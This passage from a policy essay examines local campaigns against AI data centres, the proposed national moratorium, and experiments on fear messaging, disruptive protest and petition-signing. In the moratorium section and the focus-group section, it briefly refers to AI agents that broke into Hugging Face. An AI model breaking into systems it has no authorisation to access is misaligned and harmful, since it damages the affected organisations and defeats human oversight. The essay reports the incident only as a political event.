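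People also complain about water use, noise, the loss of land and secret deals between officials and developers. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also reports a wish for local control and unease at how fast the industry is growing. According to the Uptime Institute (2026), the huge demands of AI training sites often provoke objections, but residents then tend to oppose data centres of every kind.

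Opponents doubt that developers will create the jobs they promise, but research cited in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) suggests that they are too sceptical. In counties that got their first large data centre, total private employment rose by 3.5 to 5 per cent over five to six years. The effect was larger in construction, where jobs often end when the building is finished.

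### How Trenton got its ban

Trenton is a city of about 13,000 people in south-west Ohio. Costello and Nissley (2026), in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, report that Barry Blankenship began leading a resistance group there after two projects came up. The group, Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance, wanted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 20,000 homes.

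The group could put the ban to voters without the city council's agreement because Ohio's constitution lets residents of a city with its own charter, a kind of local constitution, propose charter amendments by petition. If about a tenth of voters sign, the council must put the amendment on the ballot. The group collected enough signatures, and voters approved the ban in November 2026.

A later council can't repeal the ban by itself, because only voters can change the charter. The ban is weaker against projects already under way, since Ohio courts generally apply the rules in force when a developer applied for a permit. State legislators could also try to override it, much as Congress might override state AI laws.

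Campaigns elsewhere have used other methods:

- **Zoning hearings.** A developer often needs a council to rezone land or bring it inside the city limits. In San Marcos, Texas, the planning commission recommended a $1.5 billion campus, but hundreds of residents campaigned against it and the council rejected it for the second time.
- **Moratoriums.** Officials stop approving projects for a fixed period while they write new rules. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments doing this before anyone has proposed a project, and links to pauses in Cleveland and across New York state.
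- **Utility commissions.** These can make data centres pay more of their costs. In July 2025 Ohio's commission required new data centres above 25 megawatts in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had asked for, whether or not they used it.
- **Elections.** Voters in Festus, Missouri, threw out the city council incumbents in April 2026 after a fight over a $6 billion project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 04/10/2026* (2026).

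Some campaigns fail. In May 2026 the three commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously approved Project Stratos, a 40,000-acre development that will serve the military, while the crowd chanted "shame". One commissioner said that people have property rights and can do what they like with their land. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) is sympathetic to him and criticises officials elsewhere for giving in. Darbro, who studied several rural disputes, notes that the commissioners said they had received details of the energy project at the last moment.

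### The vote in November 2026

On 3 November voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in ten states. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio and seven were in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Some of these results matter much more than others. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Conneaut and Defiance, among others, set the same 25-megawatt limit as Trenton. A community in Wisconsin will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million. But some of the ballot questions in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, so officials can ignore the answers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also tracks referendums on zoning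 decisions and agreements with developers.

Opponents' record of 40 wins in 41 ballot measures probably exaggerates how united Americans are against data centres, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Even so, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

Opponents of data centres include people who disagree on most other issues. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes left-wing and pro-Trump populists jointly opposing the technology industry. Some of the organising began before the AI boom. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points out that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years.

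### How many projects campaigns have stopped

The best available count is Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which draws on public officials, regulatory filings and local news. It found that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects by the end of September after sustained local opposition. About half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were cancelled. The true dollar total may be higher, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost.

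Other trackers use different definitions. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the following quarter. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) gives a narrower count, by the climate company Relae, of projects stopped by community opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) estimates the investment halted in the same quarter.

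| Source | Period in 2026 | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap News | January to September | At least $260 billion cancelled, including about $130 billion from July |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 projects worth about $130 billion blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, reported by TechSpot | April to June | 45 projects worth $68 billion blocked or delayed |
| Relae, reported by Johnson | July to September | 16 projects stopped, up from seven a year earlier |
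| McLaren | July to September | $64 billion halted |

Some of these projects would not have gone ahead even without opposition. After Ohio's commission made data centres pay for the power they requested, requests to that utility fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had never been serious. It can also be unclear why a project was cancelled. The North Carolina developer blamed changes to zoning rules, but residents had also been protesting and petitioning.

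The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion is not directly comparable with that figure, because developers would have spent it over several years and many of them are not among those companies. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. The estimate included delays caused by power shortages, permits and opposition.

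### A national moratorium

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on 25 March. He presented it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity, and the bill's findings cite the 2023 pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes us out. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, her announcement began with surveillance and sexual deepfakes.

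Under the Senate text, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
2. Workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
3. New data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
4. New data centres create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

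The freeze would cover any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled servers. It would end only when one of the new laws expressly ended it, but a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions. The first condition applies only to the release of products, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

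The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, and of computers containing them, for AI data centres or large-scale AI work in any country without comparable laws. Yudkowsky says in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the people behind the proposal added this clause after he told them a foreign data centre would be just as dangerous. Few countries, if any, have laws like the ones Sanders wants, so the clause would at first block these exports to nearly every country, including American allies. It would not affect chips already abroad or those that China makes for itself.

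### Prospects after the election

In March the Associated Press wrote that the Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centres was unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). In June Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). A week later Siegel and Portuondo reported that the idea still had little support in Congress (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

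The Democrats' victory improved the chances of a national moratorium on data centres. News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats called for one on 17 November. Josh Hawley had urged his fellow Republican senators to support one before they lost their majority. But the current bill expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and a new version would face the same 60-vote rule and presidential veto as any other AI law.

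Politicians who want data centres to cover their own costs may not want to stop them from being built. An economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) stresses this difference. In February, Hawley co-sponsored a bill that would make data centres supply their own power so that households don't pay for it. Trump said he would have signed a similar bill from Senator Jon Husted, which Democrats blocked. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) notes that some Democrats also campaigned on making operators bear more of the costs. A law that shifts costs to operators looks much easier to pass than a moratorium.

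It would also be a good test of Leicht's view that other grievances control AI politics once voters care about AI. A company that builds its own power plant and keeps its neighbours' bills down has dealt with a major complaint, but the models it trains are no safer. It might even build faster because it would not have to wait for a grid connection. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht says that even would-be supporters of the Sanders bill now defend it only as a way to send a message.

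### Where the computing goes

Nobody appears to have published data on where refused projects go next. Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist who studies disputes over unpopular facilities, says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers facing organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." This is an expert's judgement, but some cases support it. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needed much less water. State regulators approved the project's power contract that December.

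*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that companies could avoid more than 95 per cent of the capacity stuck waiting for grid connections by building data centres where energy is plentiful and sending the work there. Construction would cost 44 to 47 per cent less. These figures are modelled, not observed, and they depend on how much of the work can tolerate a delay in sending data. Training tolerates delay much better than answering users' questions does, so the work that produces more capable models is among the easiest to move.

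Yudkowsky argues that blocking sites achieves little because the world has plenty of land and chips are scarce. If he is right, chips kept out of one town will go to another. But *Data Center Agglomeration* describes power as the main constraint on where companies build, and Microsoft's chief executive said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in. When sites with power are scarcer than chips, losing a site delays a company.

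The delay may still be short. Suppose the computing power available for AI would otherwise triple in a year, and campaigns prevent a fifth of the new capacity even after developers have moved what they can elsewhere. Computing power would then grow 2.6-fold and reach the tripled level about seven weeks late. The delay would grow if the campaigns succeeded every year, but researchers would keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips. A delay that governments use would have some value by Greenblatt's estimates but almost none by Yudkowsky's argument.

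### Training organisers

Some supporters care as much about the movement as about the data centres themselves. The film director Adam McKay and Philip Eubanks, who runs the Climate Emergency Fund, argued in the *Guardian* in October that communities were winning and that funders should back them. Eubanks's fund has put half its money into local groups, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*. Cohen (2026) argues in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that the issue can unite rural and urban communities.

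The campaigns have taught people to gather signatures and defeat incumbents, but they may not use those skills to seek limits on AI models. Germany's anti-nuclear protesters went on to build a party, but they objected to nuclear power itself, whereas someone who joined a data centre campaign because of her electricity bill has no particular reason to continue once that complaint is resolved.

Local limits could make AI harder to supervise. If many towns forbid data centres above 25 megawatts, some developers may spread their computers over smaller sites, whereas Yudkowsky's treaty relies on keeping them in a few places that inspectors can watch. The Sanders bill would help by requiring the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre's energy use and by letting officials inspect the sites. Inspectors would then know where the computers were, but the bill would not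 require anyone to report what was being trained on them.

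## Experiments on frightening messages and disruptive protest

Experiments can isolate the effect of alarm better than past campaigns can, because in those campaigns alarm always came with an election, a war scare or a new leader. Researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare how they respond, though the outcomes they measure range from mild concern to signing a real petition.

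### Which warnings move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

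Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's claim that they did worst "across all demographics" is too strong.

This method ranks messages against each other and can't show whether any of them works. The message ranked last could still persuade more people than no message at all. With only three messages per theme, wording also matters a lot. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about a chatbot therapist. Jobs ranked first, but in focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

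A larger British trial had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the highest one, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

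More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which harm made people sign.

The high score for environmental damage fits the size of the campaigns against data centres, but the anger, like those campaigns, may not lead to limits on AI models. Trippenbach and colleagues hope anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to independent audits and testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that legislators might only set age limits.

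### Tests that favour frightening messages

Fear looks more useful when researchers measure support for a policy. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read one article about catastrophic AI risk, which was frightening, hopeful or a mixture of the two, and a control group read none. The frightening article raised the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent, and it increased support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the other two did.

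All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and so were people who felt afraid. Johanna used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could explain part of the result.

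Other researchers have measured only concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in three countries read a story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, and stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did. Messages about extinction could do badly partly because they have no single victim to describe.

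Extinction may also seem too unlikely to be people's top concern. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which combines five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 per cent, and people thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention deserved to be the top priority.

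A real incident can make the danger easier to believe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

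The firm also rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the break-in may not be the only cause of the change in results. Weeks after the break-in, most participants had never heard of it, which suggests it had alarmed officials and journalists much more than voters. Participants supported the six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

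Trippenbach and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why campaigns against nuclear weapons drew crowds. Nuclear war was also an abstract prospect, but people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. On this view, extinction could become a more effective message as AI systems do more frightening things, and a ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date.

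*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. After the talk, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe if development continues unimpeded was 70 per cent. They had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they are not typical voters.

The evidence so far suggests that talk of extinction does not distract people from present harms, which campaigners also worry about. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, cited in the same essay that describes the British trial. Stories about existential risk increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about more immediate problems.

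In real politics, people hear from both sides, so a campaigner who tests a warning without a reply from the other side will probably overestimate how well it works. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive messages lowered support for regulation. However, Engagious found that participants mostly disbelieved optimistic claims about health and the economy, so the industry may have to choose its promises carefully.

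### What decades of fear research found

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about health. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and looked at attitudes, intentions and behaviour together.

The average effect was modest but reliable, at 0.29 standard deviations. About 61 per cent of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the average for the others, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

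Frightening messages worked better when they also told people what to do and assured them that it would help. The researcher Kim Witte's explanation is that people who think a threat is serious try to reduce the danger if they believe they can do something about it. If they believe nothing is likely to help, they try to reduce their fear instead, for example by not thinking about the threat.

Witte's theory implies that a hopeless message could backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found circumstances in which frightening messages had weaker effects, but none in which they backfired on average. This counts against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that talk of extinction triggers psychological defences. Their argument relies partly on terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death cling to their existing beliefs. A group of 21 laboratories later failed to reproduce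 one of the theory's best-known results.

Most of this research is about things that one person can do alone. A smoker can quit and expect to live longer, but nobody can make themselves safe from a superintelligence, and one letter to a legislator is unlikely to change a law. An AI campaign therefore has to convince people both that regulation would reduce the danger and that their own small contribution would help to achieve it. Johanna's results are consistent with the first requirement. ControlAI's online tool for writing to members of parliament gives people a way to contribute, but showing that these messages work requires separate evidence.

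Research on climate messages suggests that fear isn't always the best choice. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 31,324 Americans each did a short exercise, such as writing about protecting the environment for patriotic reasons. The researchers compared 17 approaches, and positive ones did most to encourage collective action. However, Americans have heard frightening claims about the climate for decades, so another climate warning may have less effect than a warning about AI would.

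### Disruptive protest and moderate groups

Protesters who block roads or damage property usually make themselves unpopular. In experiments published in 2020 as *The Activist's Dilemma*, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff repeatedly found that people who read about more extreme protests identified less with the protesters and supported their movement less.

But a radical group can make a moderate one look more reasonable. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published two experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group whose tactics or demands were either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands combined with ordinary tactics had no such effect. An increase in support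 for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals is called a positive radical flank effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas licences in Britain, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. The study had no control group, because the whole country heard about the protests, so other news that month could have contributed to the rise.

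Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* used three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken around an earlier round of protests, and found that support for climate policies did not fall. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial that copies ordinary news reading more closely. The researchers picked 100 real articles about disruptive environmental protests, favouring those with more readers, and showed each to about 26 people. The 2,573 readers then gave more weight to the environment as an issue than 649 people who had read no article. The preliminary results for other attitudes were mixed but mostly positive. Nobody knows how long the change lasts, and people who miss a hospital appointment because of a blocked road may react very differently from people who read an article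 about a protest.

There is much less evidence on AI protest groups. PauseAI held its largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this turnout with the more than 1,800 signatures against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but 300 is still very few for London. Nobody appears to have tested whether groups that block AI companies' offices make moderate AI safety organisations more popular. The effect may depend on people being able to tell the two apart, and few voters could name a group of either kind.

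### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. A campaign generally counted as successful if it achieved its main goal within about a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the outcome. Chenoweth later reported that success rates since 2010 had fallen to less than 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and about 8 per cent for violent ones.

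These campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A group that wants AI companies to audit their models has a much smaller demand and can pursue it through elections and courts. Chenoweth also observed that governments almost never survived once 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part in protests against them. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The nuclear freeze march of 1982 drew less than 0.5 per cent of the population, yet Reagan's officials took the campaign seriously.

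Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation applies only partly to democratic lawmaking. Nonviolent campaigns attracted far more people because more people are willing to march than to fight, and the size of a campaign matters to elected politicians too. But large peaceful crowds can also persuade soldiers to disobey a dictator, which has no close equivalent when a legislature is considering a bill.

A nearer comparison is Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding*, a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Peaceful protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked them, moved news coverage and speeches in Congress towards civil rights, while attention moved towards crime and order when protesters started the violence. Wasow estimates that violent protests shifted between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters to the Republicans in 1968. But the study concerns large and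 repeated unrest, so it provides little evidence about what one attacker can do.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The April 2026 attack that prompted Yudkowsky's essay against violence was small. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay from the following month, says that a single Molotov cocktail got no further than the driveway gate. It names the attacker as Daniel Moreno-Gama and says he was carrying a letter that made his intentions clear and writings that predicted near-certain extinction from AI. He had published a post on the same theme a couple of months earlier.

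The accused man had not been tried, though the blogger treats his guilt as settled. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he appeared in court on 8 July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, at which a California judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Details about his mental health also came out, which makes it harder to claim that any particular argument drove him to act.

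If the attack turned the public against AI regulation, the effect was too small to show in later polls. In an AI Policy Institute poll of likely voters on 10 and 11 June, two months after the attack, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found 73 per cent concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards. By then people could also have been reacting to the summer's break-ins.

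To detect a smaller effect, pollsters would have had to ask the same question shortly before and after the attack, and none appears to have done so. Even then, with a margin of error of about four points in each poll, a change of less than six points would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

The attack did not obviously change policy either. Trump's June order and Illinois's July law both went ahead, but there is no sign that the attack helped them.

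### From a survey answer to a law

Answers to survey questions about AI depend heavily on the wording. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a neutral answer if they can. In a Pew survey, 37 per cent did so, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the majority for any particular policy is less clear. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent depending on how the question described it.

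Changing someone's opinion may also do little to make them act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. Signing a petition counted only if people went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But there was almost no correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how much it increased signing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

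The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed with the petition, and gained signatures mostly among people who already agreed. Most Americans already say they want rules for AI, so on this issue the people who already agree matter more. Studies that measure concern or policy support, as most of those on AI risk do, are therefore a poor guide to which message will get people to write to legislators. The participants were also paid for their attention, which no campaign can count on getting from the public.

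Campaigners then have to turn those signatures into votes in a legislature. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole tested this step in Michigan by randomly choosing which state legislators would receive calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. In 2015 they reported that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. That is a large effect for a few phone calls, but no industry with a $100 million super PAC opposed the bill.
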